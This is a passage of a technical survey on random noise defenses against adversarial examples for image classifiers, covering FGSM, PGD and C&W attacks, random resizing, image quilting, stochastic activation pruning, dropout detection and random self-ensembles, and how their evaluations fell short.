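# Random noise defenses against adversarial examples, from their defeat in 2018 to certified Gaussian smoothing

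## Adversarial examples and why random noise looked like a defense

Random noise defenses try to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples by making predictions partly random. An adversarial example is an input altered by a small, deliberately chosen perturbation so that a classifier gets it wrong, even though the picture looks the same to a person. In 2017 and 2018, several groups proposed defenses that randomly resized the image, disturbed the network's internal activations, or took a vote over noisy copies of the input. Attackers soon defeated the best-known of these by averaging over the randomness. Within a year of those attacks, other researchers proved that when the vote uses Gaussian noise (drawn independently for each pixel value from a bell curve), small enough perturbations can't change the prediction.

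The term "adversarial examples" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), in which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues used optimization to search for the smallest change that would make a network mislabel an image. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied. They also compared these changes with random noise, and the results explain much of the later interest in noise. When they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1, the digits became hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. On two of their small networks, random noise of 0.1 per pixel, larger than those adversarial changes, caused no errors.

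### What the attacker knows and does

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. For random defenses, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, also assume that the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the actual draws. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker who can only query a model can train a substitute, attack that, and use the resulting adversarial examples against the original. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give this as their reason for assuming full access.

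"Small" also needs a definition. Carlini and Wagner use the family of norms

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $v$ is the perturbation, written as one long list of changes to pixel values. Setting $p=2$ gives the L2 size, the ordinary Euclidean length. Setting $p=1$ gives the L1 size, the sum of the absolute changes. The L∞ size is the largest change to any one coordinate. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and a shift of 1/32 in every one of them (8 brightness levels out of 256) has L∞ size 0.031, L2 size 1.73 and L1 size 96. Switching a single coordinate from fully off to fully on has size 1 in all three. So the first change is much the smaller by L∞ and much the larger by L1, and a claim of robustness means little until it names its measure. Carlini and Wagner decline to say which measure is best, and add that none of them matches human perception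 perfectly.

The attacks relevant here all use the gradient, a list of slopes, one per pixel, that measure how the classifier's loss (its penalty for a wrong answer) responds to a small change in that pixel. $L(x,y)$ denotes the loss on image $x$ with true label $y$.

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

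$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

It moves every pixel by the same amount $\varepsilon$, each in whichever direction raises the loss.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats that step, here in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, use:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t,y))\big).$$

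It takes many small steps of size $\alpha$, and after each one the projection $\Pi$ moves the image back within the allowed distance of the original.

Carlini and Wagner's own attack, C&W for short, has no fixed distance limit:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big).$$

It looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the score $Z_t$ of a chosen wrong label beat all the other scores.

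The constant $c$ sets the balance between keeping the perturbation small and making the attack succeed, and a binary search finds a good value. The constant $\kappa$ sets how far the wrong label must be ahead. A narrow lead is enough when $\kappa$ is zero, while higher values push the image further past the decision boundary. C&W needs more computation than FGSM but finds smaller perturbations, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the stronger benchmark.

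Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, which gave them a reason to treat PGD as a general test. The experiments covered only two datasets of small images, and the conjecture assumes that the gradient the attacker computes is useful.

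### Why noise and attacks behave so differently

The difference is easy to work out for a linear classifier. Suppose it computes a score $w\cdot x + b$ from 3,072 inputs and labels an image "cat" when the score is positive. If the weight vector $w$ has length 1, an image with a score of 0.5 lies at an L2 distance of 0.5 from the decision boundary, where the score is zero.

Now add Gaussian noise $z$ with noise level $\sigma = 0.1$, meaning a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate. Its squared length is a sum of 3,072 terms that average 0.01 each, so its length comes to about $0.1\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 5.5$. That is eleven times the distance to the boundary. But the score changes only by $w\cdot z$, and this has standard deviation

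$$\sigma\|w\|_2 = 0.1.$$

Most of the noise points along directions that have no effect on the score, and the contributions that do affect it largely cancel. Noise changes the label only in a five-standard-deviation event, which happens about once in 3.5 million draws. The attacker instead subtracts $0.5\,w$, a perturbation of length 0.5 that moves the input exactly to the boundary.

The L∞ comparison is just as lopsided. If all the weights have equal magnitude, FGSM reaches the boundary by changing each coordinate by 0.009, a little over two brightness levels. Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples, since many tiny changes that all push the same way add up to a large one. They also noted that zero-mean noise has an expected dot product of zero with any fixed vector, which makes it poor training material. Their control experiments supported this. A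 network trained on digits without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, and networks trained with two kinds of random noise misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on adversarial examples cut the figure to 17.9%.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that a perturbation in a random direction must be roughly $\sqrt d$ times as long as the shortest one that works to change a classifier's output, where $d$ is the number of inputs. For 3,072 inputs, the factor is about 55. The proof covers linear classifiers and those with curved boundaries that do not bend too sharply. Franceschi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, obtained the same scaling for Gaussian noise on linear classifiers with randomly chosen weights.

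Fawzi and colleagues also considered an attacker who can choose any perturbation within a random subspace of $m$ dimensions. They predicted that this attacker needs a perturbation $\sqrt{d/m}$ times as long as the shortest one in the full $d$-dimensional space. On four trained networks, with $m$ as small as $d/100$, the measured ratio averaged within about 10% of the prediction. This is bad for a defender, because an attacker restricted to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long, which may still be invisible on a large photograph.

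The linear picture has limits. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks bend more along FGSM directions than along random ones, and that an image and its FGSM counterpart do not lie in the same linear region. The $\sqrt d$ factor is a good guide to scale but a poor guide to the space right around an adversarial example, and the case for noise as a defense depended on what that space looks like.

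### The two hopes

Random noise looked like a defense for two reasons. If classifiers can still recognize ordinary images with a little noise added, but adversarial examples depend on a precise arrangement of tiny changes, then noise might disrupt the attack without affecting ordinary images much. Randomness might also leave an attacker who cannot predict it without a reliable gradient to follow. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) put forward both ideas in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. They argued that iterative attacks fit their perturbations so closely to one particular network that resizing or padding the image may destroy the effect, and that a white-box attacker does not know which random transformation the defense will apply.

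The first hope fails on the linear classifier. If an attacker stops as soon as the label flips, the image might have a score of −0.01. Noise with $\sigma=0.1$ then restores the right label in 46% of draws and almost never changes the label of the clean image, but 46% is less than half, so a majority vote would still pick the wrong label. The attacker can also keep going. A perturbation of length 1.0 instead of 0.5 moves the score to −0.5, where the wrong label is exactly as stable under noise as the right one was on the clean image. In high dimension, random noise rarely changes a label that has some room around it, whether that label is right or wrong.

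The second hope also fails for a linear classifier. The gradient of the score is $w$ whatever noise is added to the input, so the attacker still has the exact gradient.

Both hopes therefore depend on curvature, which the linear model lacks. Noise can rescue an adversarial example only if the example lies in a thin misclassified region, mostly surrounded by correctly classified inputs. For randomness to spoil the gradient, the slopes must change a good deal from one draw to the next. Real networks are curved enough for either to be possible, so researchers had to measure whether either occurred in practice.

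### Early measurements around adversarial examples

Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, investigated whether adversarial examples are isolated points or parts of large regions. They used a linear and a convolutional classifier for MNIST digits, and a large network called OverFeat for ImageNet photographs. For each classifier, they made 125 adversarial images, added Gaussian noise at strengths scaled to the adversarial distortion, and recorded the labels of 100 noisy copies at each strength. They did the same with the original images.

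Adversarial images needed noise considerably stronger than the original distortion to leave the adversarial region completely, especially with the ImageNet network. The original images were much more stable still, as the first hope for a noise defense had assumed, but the adversarial pockets were not thin. Individual images also varied a lot around the averages. On ImageNet, with noise about as strong as the distortion, either all the noisy copies of an image kept their label or all of them switched, for nearly every image. On digits, a small amount of noise returned more adversarial images to the right label with the linear classifier than with the convolutional one, but at high noise levels more of the linear classifier's images stayed adversarial.

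Other results from the period were mixed. *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2014) found adversarial perturbations fairly robust to added Gaussian noise, though blurring weakened them considerably. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) found that blur, noise and JPEG compression stopped adversarial examples from iterative attacks at rates that reached 80% to 90%. No transformation stopped every example, and one-step FGSM examples survived most often. I expect attack strength explains much of the disagreement, since an example that barely crosses the decision boundary is easy to push back across it, but these experiments did not isolate that factor.

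The 2014 paper also warned that an attacker can propagate the gradient back through any pre-processing a defender adds and look for new adversarial examples. People designing later defenses might have taken this warning more seriously. All of these measurements used adversarial examples made against a plain network, with noise added afterwards, so none of them tested an attacker who planned for the noise.

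### One draw, many draws and the expected classifier

"Randomized" can describe three kinds of classifier, and a result about one may not hold for another. Let $f(x,r)$ be the label probabilities that the base classifier (the underlying network) gives for input $x$ and random draw $r$.

A single-draw defense samples $r$ once per query and returns the resulting prediction, so the same image may get different labels on different queries. If 60% of draws give the right label, an attacker who can resubmit the image will soon get an error.

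A defense can sample several noise vectors $r_1,\dots,r_n$ and either average the resulting probabilities or take a majority vote over the labels. The two methods can disagree. If three draws give "cat" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05 against "dog", the vote gives cat and the average gives dog. Voting amplifies whatever majority exists around the input, even if that majority is wrong. With two labels and 101 draws, the vote is right about 98% of the time if 60% of draws are correct, but only about 2% of the time if 40% are correct, which is far worse than a single draw.

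The expected classifier is the ideal that these averages approach as $n$ grows:

$$\bar f(x) = \mathbb{E}_r\,[f(x,r)].$$

For votes, the counterpart is the label that a random draw is most likely to produce. The expected classifier is a fixed function of the input, like an ordinary network, so whether it has an adversarial example within a given distance of an image does not depend on the random draws. Nobody can compute it exactly for a deep network, but sampling can approximate it. With 100 draws, the estimate of a probability is accurate to within about 0.05, and with 10,000 draws, to within about 0.005.

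Averaging can still help, because it can move a curved boundary away from the image. In the linear example the boundary stays where it is, since the noise is symmetric and the majority label always matches the label without noise. But the second hope, that noise would leave the attacker without a usable gradient, fails for the expected classifier. A white-box attacker knows the distribution of $r$, can draw as many samples as the defender can, and can average their gradients to estimate the gradient of $\bar f$. Athalye and colleagues attacked randomized defenses this way.

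## Random resizing, image quilting and activation pruning

Three of the defenses that Athalye and colleagues attacked appeared at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They add randomness in different places. Xie and colleagues resize and shift the image before a network classifies it. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, crop the image or rebuild it from other material. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, switch off parts of the network. All three groups reported high accuracy under attack, but the attackers in their tests had very different levels of knowledge about the defense. Only Dhillon and colleagues averaged gradients over fresh random draws.

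### Random resizing and padding

Xie and colleagues add two steps in front of an ordinary classifier for ImageNet photographs of 299 by 299 pixels. The first step picks a whole number $r$ from 299 to 330 at random and resizes the image to $r$ by $r$. The second places the result at a random position on a 331 by 331 canvas and fills the rest with zeros. An image of size $r$ fits on the canvas in $(331-r+1)^2$ positions, so the number of distinct patterns is

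$$\sum_{r=299}^{330}(331-r+1)^2 = 12{,}528.$$

The network needs no retraining. This is a single-draw defense because each prediction uses one pattern. Each reported accuracy is the average of three runs, which reduces noise in the measurement but does not make individual predictions more stable.

"Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization" tested its defense on 5,000 ImageNet images that four networks all classified correctly, so every undefended network started at 100% accuracy. Adding random resizing and padding lowered accuracy on clean images to between 97.3% and 99.3%. The attacks were FGSM, at L∞ limits of 2, 5 and 10 brightness levels, and two iterative methods, C&W and DeepFool. Like C&W, DeepFool looks for a small L2 perturbation, which it finds by repeatedly treating the classifier as linear and stepping toward the nearest boundary.

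They gave the attacker three levels of knowledge. The weakest attacker did not know about the random steps and attacked the plain network. The next knew about them but computed gradients for one fixed pattern, with the image at its original size in the center of the canvas. The strongest optimized against 21 fixed patterns together, covering five image sizes placed in the corners and the center. These are the accuracies for one of the networks, Inception-v3, with the last column measured on only 500 images:

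| Attack | No defense | Defended, attacker unaware | Defended, one pattern | Defended, 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2 levels | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, 10 levels | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| C&W | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The iterative attacks barely worked until the attacker used many patterns. Xie and colleagues took this as evidence that such attacks overfit to one network. But DeepFool and C&W also tend to leave an image just past the decision boundary, where a small change can move it back across.

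A smaller experiment fits either explanation. It used images enlarged to 330 by 330, which leaves only four positions on the canvas. The attacks were optimized against three positions and tested on the fourth. Accuracy under C&W was 0.8% on the attacker's positions and 70.2% on the new one, so a one-pixel shift was enough to defeat most of the attacks.

The defense did much worse against FGSM. Against 21 patterns, FGSM with a perturbation of 10 levels reduced the defended network's accuracy to 32.8%, about the same as the undefended network's. It also did more damage than C&W, although iterative attacks should normally be stronger. Athalye and colleagues list this reversal as a sign that a defense is hiding a useful gradient rather than removing adversarial examples. The perturbation sizes differ here, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the result was a reason to try a stronger iterative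 attack.

The 21-pattern attack came closest to averaging over the randomness, but its patterns never changed. C&W left 0.6% accuracy on those patterns but 62.9% on the patterns that the defense drew, so the perturbations had fitted the 21 patterns rather than the whole distribution. The paper that proposed the defense called an attack on all 12,528 patterns "computationally impossible" and added that it might not converge. An attacker doesn't need to use them all, though, and Athalye and colleagues later reduced the defense's accuracy to zero by sampling new patterns at every gradient step.

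Xie and colleagues also combined their random steps with ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples made from several other networks. This combination did best, scoring 86.1% against C&W and 87.9% against FGSM with 10 levels in the 21-pattern test. Randomness contributed little to the FGSM result, since the trained network alone scored 90.2% under direct attack.

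### Second place in the NIPS 2017 competition

A modified version of this combination was entered in a competition that Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017, a large machine learning conference. The entry used only sizes from 310 to 330, flipped the image left to right half of the time, and averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns. The limit on sizes left 7,588 distinct patterns, counting the flips. The entry scored 0.924 and came second among 107 defenses, while the same trained network without the random steps scored 0.773 and came 56th.

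The competition was a tougher test than most because independent teams wrote the attacks, but those teams knew little about their targets. Under the rules described in *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018), attackers had to fool unknown classifiers on 5,000 previously unseen images, within L∞ limits of 4 to 16 brightness levels. Each defense's score was its average accuracy over all 156 attacks. Of these, 65 aimed for a particular wrong label, and the organizers describe such attacks as much weaker than those that aim for any error.

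The organizers also calculated each defense's accuracy against the attack that hurt it most. The randomized entry, which ranked second overall, scored 25.2%. The highest score on this measure was 53.6%, from the entry that finished 24th. An attacker with no knowledge of the random steps could therefore make the randomized defense misclassify about three images in four, so its high average accuracy over many attacks did not show that it would withstand a strong one.

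### Crops, missing pixels and quilting

Guo and colleagues tried five ways of transforming an image before classification, and not all of them are random.

| Transformation | What happens to the image | Random part |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and rescaling | The defense takes 30 crops of 90 by 90 pixels, enlarges them to 224 by 224 and averages the predictions | Position of each crop |
| Bit-depth reduction | Each color value keeps 3 bits, or 8 possible levels | None |
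| JPEG compression | Standard compression at quality 75 | None |
| Total variance minimization | The defense drops half of the pixel values and reconstructs a smooth image from the others | Which values remain |
| Image quilting | Patches from clean photographs replace every part of the image | Choice among the 10 closest patches, in some experiments |

In total variance minimization, a random mask $M$ marks the pixel values to keep. The defense then looks for the image $z$ that solves

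$$\min_z\ \|M\odot(z-x)\|_2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $\mathrm{TV}(z)$ adds up the differences between neighboring pixels, and $\lambda$ is 0.03. The first term keeps $z$ close to the input at the surviving pixels. The second penalizes fine detail, which includes most adversarial perturbations.

Quilting uses a bank of one million 5-by-5-pixel patches from ImageNet training images. For every patch of the input, the defense finds the $K$ most similar patches, picks one at random, and joins neighboring patches along the seams where they match best. The final picture contains only pixels that the attacker never touched, but the attacker still has some influence because the perturbed input determines which patches count as similar.

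All three random methods have a large number of possible patterns. A single crop has 18,225 possible positions. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colors has $2^{150{,}528}$ possible masks, and quilting with 10 candidates for every patch allows more than $10^{2000}$ combinations. There are too many patterns to list, but their number doesn't determine how many samples an attacker needs to estimate an average.

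Guo and colleagues argued that a strong defensive transformation should be both random and hard to differentiate. For example, an attacker can pass gradients through a median filter, but not easily through a discrete choice of patches. They wrote that randomness forces the attacker to find one perturbation that works on the whole distribution of transformed images. They expected this to hold even when the attacker knows both the network and the transformation.

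None of their experiments tested such an attacker. In the setting they call gray-box, the attacker has the network's weights but does not know that a transformation exists. In their black-box setting, the attacker has only a different network, trained on ordinary images. The attacks were FGSM, an iterative version of FGSM, DeepFool and C&W, and none of them differentiated through a transformation or averaged over its randomness. Perturbation sizes, measured as the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, went up to about 0.08.

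"Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations" first tested the defenses on a ResNet-50 network that was 76% accurate on clean ImageNet images, without retraining it. In this gray-box test, averaging over 30 crops gave the right label for 40% to 60% of the attacked images, and total variance minimization and quilting did so for 30% to 40%. Quilting also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. The paper then tested new networks, trained on transformed images, against the same adversarial images, which made the test black-box. Quilting now defeated 80% to 90% of the attacks, even near the largest perturbation size.

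The advantage shrank when the attacker could use the retrained weights. At a relative size of 0.06, the quilting network, which had about 70% accuracy on clean images, scored 64.1% against C&W images made for the old network and 30.5% against images made for itself. Accuracy with cropping fell from 65.4% on clean images to 41.1% under C&W. With total variance minimization, it fell from 66.3% to 48.4% under C&W and 31.4% under FGSM. A network with ensemble adversarial training scored 80.3% on clean images and 69.2% against FGSM, but only 1.8% against DeepFool. The paper notes that this comparison helped its defenses in one way, because the attacker knew nothing of the transformations, and hurt them in another, because they assumed no prior knowledge of the attacks.

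The gray-box results don't support their conclusion that randomness is "particularly crucial" to a strong defense. An attacker who ignores the transformation never has to deal with its randomness, so the results can only reflect how well each transformation damages a finished perturbation. Bit-depth reduction and JPEG did worst in the gray-box test on retrained networks, but they also change the picture much less than quilting does. In the experiment where quilting stopped 80% to 90% of attacks, $K$ was set to 1, so the defense always took the closest patch and involved no randomness.

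### Stochastic activation pruning

Dhillon and colleagues leave the image alone and apply random pruning to the activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes for the next. They call the method stochastic activation pruning, or SAP. Suppose a layer has $m$ activations $h_1,\dots,h_m$. SAP gives each one a probability in proportion to its magnitude,

$$p_j = \frac{|h_j|}{\sum_{k=1}^m |h_k|},$$

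and then draws $r$ times from this distribution, with replacement. An activation survives if at least one draw picks it, which has probability

$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r.$$

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) keeps a random subset of activations, sets the others to zero, and divides each kept activation $h_j$ by $q_j$, its probability of being kept. The resulting value $\hat h_j$ is $h_j/q_j$ with probability $q_j$ and zero otherwise, so its average is exactly $h_j$.

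In a layer with 1,000 activations and 1,000 draws, an activation of average magnitude survives 63% of the time, and SAP then multiplies it by 1.58. An activation ten times the average almost always survives and hardly changes. One a tenth of the average survives 9.5% of the time, and SAP then multiplies it by 10.5. Whenever $r=m$, SAP scales up any very small surviving activation to about the layer's average magnitude. This makes individual runs noisy and their gradients even noisier.

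SAP can be applied to a trained network without further training. Any nonempty subset of a layer's nonzero activations can survive, so a layer with 1,000 of them has about $10^{301}$ possible pruning patterns. Dhillon and colleagues averaged the output over several runs but did not say how many. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, used 100 runs and set $r$ to the width of the layer, as Dhillon and colleagues suggest.

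The argument for SAP comes from game theory. Dhillon and colleagues describe a contest in which the defender chooses a distribution $\pi$ over altered networks $M$, and the attacker, who knows $\pi$, chooses a distribution $\rho$ over allowed perturbations $\delta$:

$$\min_\pi \max_\rho\ \mathbb{E}_{M\sim\pi,\ \delta\sim\rho}\big[L(M,x+\delta,y)\big].$$

In games like this the best strategy is generally random, just as a rock-paper-scissors player should not always choose rock. But this is only a reason to think that some random mixture is best, not that SAP is close to it. The SAP paper also tested Gaussian noise on the weights, Gaussian noise on the activations and ordinary dropout. The game-theoretic argument applies to those too, yet none of them made the network noticeably more robust, and the paper left the reason as an open question. Averaging the output over many random runs weakens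 the argument further, because it makes the defense predictable again.

The group behind SAP tested it on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 89.8% accurate. Unlike the other two groups, they assumed that the attacker knew the defense and could sample from it. Their FGSM attack averaged the gradient over 100 draws. Using more draws made the attack stronger, but even with 1,000, the most they tried, SAP remained more accurate than the undefended network at L∞ limits of 1 and 2 brightness levels.

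The iterative attack averaged over 10 draws at each step. The authors also attacked the undefended network and tried the resulting images on SAP:

| L∞ limit (brightness levels) | Undefended network | SAP, attack made on SAP | SAP, attack made on undefended network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.8% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| 1 | 66.3% | 82.0% | 75.2% |
| 2 | 50.1% | 80.2% | 67.0% |
| 4 | 31.0% | 76.7% | 50.8% |

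SAP lowers accuracy on clean images by 6.5 percentage points. Judging by the third column, it more than doubles accuracy under attack at a limit of 4, but an attacker who ignores SAP does far better, cutting accuracy to 50.8%. Any white-box attacker can do this, so 76.7% overestimates SAP's robustness. The SAP paper explained the gap by noting that iterative attacks on SAP are noisier and need much more computation. That makes adversarial examples harder to find, but it isn't evidence that they don't exist.

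The attack was also short. It moved one brightness level per step, so it took four steps at a limit of 4, whereas Athalye and colleagues use between 100 and 10,000. They wrote that SAP's designers had tested it only with single gradient steps. That overlooks this experiment, though four noisy steps are not many more than one. Computing time was probably part of the reason for taking so few steps. One gradient computation for 512 images took about 20 seconds on eight GPUs, and 1,000 draws took about six hours.

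Dhillon and colleagues also added SAP to an adversarially trained network. It made little difference under small perturbations, but added 7.8 and 7.9 points at perturbation limits of 16 and 32 levels. In tests on agents playing six Atari games, SAP lowered the score in every game by 4.5% to 65.8% when there was no attack, but raised it in nearly every case under attack.

### Dropout as a detector

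Randomness can also serve to flag a suspicious input instead of correcting its label. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, built a detector from dropout, a training method that switches off a random set of units at each step. Normally all the units are back on once training ends. The detector leaves dropout running, passes the same image through the network $T=50$ times, and measures how much the output probabilities $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$ vary:

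$$U(x)=\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T \|\hat y_i\|_2^2-\Big\|\frac1T\sum_{i=1}^T \hat y_i\Big\|_2^2.$$

If every run gives "cat" 0.9 and "dog" 0.1, $U$ is zero. If half the runs give those probabilities and the other half give the reverse, $U$ is 0.32. The network must have been trained with dropout but needs no other changes. Applying dropout to $n$ units allows $2^n$ patterns of dropped units.

Detecting adversarial images with dropout depends on where those images lie. Natural images probably occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pixel values. An adversarial perturbation is assumed to move an image off this surface, because it changes the network's answer without changing what a person sees. Training data only constrain the network near the surface, so the smaller networks that dropout produces should agree on natural images and disagree elsewhere. The method also relies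 on a proof by Gal and Ghahramani that a network trained with dropout approximates a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its data.

A misclassified image can lie well inside the wrong class's region, where all the runs agree. For such cases, a second measure compares the image's activations in the last hidden layer with those of training images from the predicted class. A simple classifier, trained on adversarial examples from the same attacks used in testing, combined the two measures.

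The attacks targeted networks for MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and SVHN house numbers, without a fixed distortion limit. On CIFAR-10, where the network was 82.6% accurate on clean images, a C&W attack that limits the number of altered pixels raised $U$ above its value for the original image in 92.9% of cases. Results for repeated FGSM depended on when it stopped. When it stopped at the first wrong label, after an average L2 change of 0.48, $U$ rose for 83.4% of images. When it continued to an average change of 2.14, $U$ rose for only 4.0%. Nearly all of those images gave steadier predictions than the clean photographs, as the linear model predicts for an image pushed well past the boundary.

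The second measure caught most of these, and the combined detector ranked an adversarial image above a normal or noisy one 85.5% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 92.6% on MNIST. These figures do not show how many attacks the detector would catch at a tolerable false-alarm rate, and *The Odds are Odd* (2019) notes that Feinman and colleagues do not report detection and false-alarm rates separately. The attacks Feinman and colleagues used also targeted only the classifier and did not try to keep $U$ low or average over the dropout draws. Carlini and Wagner tried this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and evaded the dropout test, although on CIFAR they needed nearly five times as much distortion.

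## Random self-ensembles: noise layers and averaged predictions

Xie and colleagues added randomness to networks that were already trained, as did Dhillon and colleagues. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) used noise during training as well. Their random self-ensemble (RSE) adds fresh Gaussian noise before every convolution layer, both in training and in use, and averages the output probabilities of several noisy runs. The paper first appeared in December 2017. By the time a revised version appeared at the 2018 European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), Athalye and colleagues had published their attacks. In that version, Liu and colleagues accept that the three ICLR defenses fail against white-box attackers, and they present RSE as robust against such attackers.

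### The algorithm

A convolution layer computes its output by sliding small filters across its input. In front of each one, RSE inserts a noise layer, which turns an input $h$ into $h+\epsilon$, where every entry of $\epsilon$ is an independent Gaussian draw with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Pick a training image $x$ with label $y$.
2. Draw new noise for every noise layer.
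3. Compute the loss of this noisy network and its gradient with respect to the weights.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss.

To classify an image, RSE runs the network $n$ times with new noise each time, adds up the probabilities and picks the label with the largest total:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k \sum_{j=1}^{n} f_{\epsilon_j}(x)_k.$$

For VGG16, a standard network with 13 convolution layers, the ECCV settings on CIFAR-10 are $\sigma=0.2$ for the first noise layer, $\sigma=0.1$ for the rest, and $n=50$. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so the input noise has a standard deviation of 51 brightness levels, which is plainly visible.

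An ordinary ensemble averages several separately trained networks, all of which must be stored. Liu and colleagues give the example of AlexNet, which takes up 240 MB, so 100 of them would need 24 GB. RSE stores a single set of weights and gets a different network from each draw of the noise, but 50 runs take 50 times as much computation as one.

Noise inside the network is harder to interpret than noise on the pixels, because activations have no fixed range. If training makes one layer's activations ten times larger and the next layer's weights ten times smaller, the network computes the same function, but noise of 0.1 added between them has a tenth of the effect. Only the first noise layer, which acts on the pixels, is sure to disturb the network by a known amount.

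### Why the averaged model is accurate

Liu and colleagues use Jensen's inequality to connect the training loss with the loss of the averaged model. Let $f_\epsilon(x)_y$ be the probability that a run with noise $\epsilon$ gives to the right label. The loss of that run is $-\log f_\epsilon(x)_y$. The function $-\log$ is convex (it curves upward everywhere), so its average is never below its value at the average:

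$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[-\log f_\epsilon(x)_y\big]\ \ge\ -\log \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[f_\epsilon(x)_y\big].$$

Training minimizes the left side, and the right side is the loss of the expected classifier. Suppose one run gives the right label a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1. Their losses are 0.11 and 2.30, which average 1.20. The average probability is 0.5, which has a loss of 0.69.

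This step holds for noise of any size, and it also bounds the error rate. If the averaged model's loss on an image is below $\log 2\approx 0.69$, the right label has more than half of the average probability, so the model predicts it. A mean loss of 0.1 over a set of images therefore means that at most 14% of them are misclassified.

The published argument then adds a second inequality, which weakens it because only the first bears on accuracy. The second replaces the right label $y$ with the predicted label $\hat y$. This cannot increase the loss, because $\hat y$ has the highest average probability by definition. But $-\log$ of that probability only measures confidence, so a model that gives 99% to a wrong label still has a loss of just 0.01.

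Neither inequality shows that RSE resists attacks. Jensen's inequality also holds at a perturbed image $x+\delta$, but RSE never trains on such images, so the left side may be large there. The argument explains only why a network trained with noise can still classify ordinary photographs well.

### The Lipschitz argument

That reason is supposed to come from a Taylor expansion. A function's Lipschitz constant $L$ is the steepest slope it has anywhere:

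$$|\ell(x)-\ell(x')|\le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

A small perturbation can't raise the loss much if $L$ is small. Liu and colleagues claim that training with noise is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on $L$.

Write $\ell(\epsilon)$ for the loss as a function of the noise and expand it around zero noise. The first-order term averages to zero because positive and negative noise cancel. The second-order term leaves

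$$\mathbb{E}_\epsilon[\ell(\epsilon)]\ \approx\ \ell(0)+\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2\ell(0)\big).$$

The trace $\mathrm{Tr}$ sums the curvature of the loss along every coordinate. (The December 2017 version had a squared matrix norm here, which the ECCV version corrected.) The next step is to assume that the loss is convex, so no direction has negative curvature. The trace then lies between the largest entry of the curvature matrix and $d$ times that entry, where $d$ is the number of coordinates. The last step replaces the trace with $L$.

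That last step fails even if every assumption holds, because $L$ measures slope and the trace measures curvature. The loss $\ell(\epsilon)=100\epsilon$ is convex with $L=100$, but it has no curvature, so noise adds no penalty.

The argument partly holds for the usual classification loss. For a linear classifier with two labels and weights $w$ that gives the right label probability $p$, the trace for input noise is $p(1-p)\|w\|_2^2$. Training with noise therefore discourages large weights, mostly on images where the classifier is unsure. But halving all the weights and the bias halves the slope without moving the decision boundary, so the image is as close to the boundary as before. A lower Lipschitz constant protects the prediction only if the right label's lead does not shrink in proportion.

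Real networks also break the assumptions. The input noise has a length of about $0.2\times\sqrt{3072}\approx 11$, while C&W fooled the undefended VGG16 more than 99% of the time with an average perturbation of only 0.21. An expansion around zero noise is unreliable for noise this large. VGG16's units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, so its scores are made of linear pieces joined at kinks. Within one piece the loss is convex, but the noise carries the input across many kinks, which derivatives at a single point don't capture.

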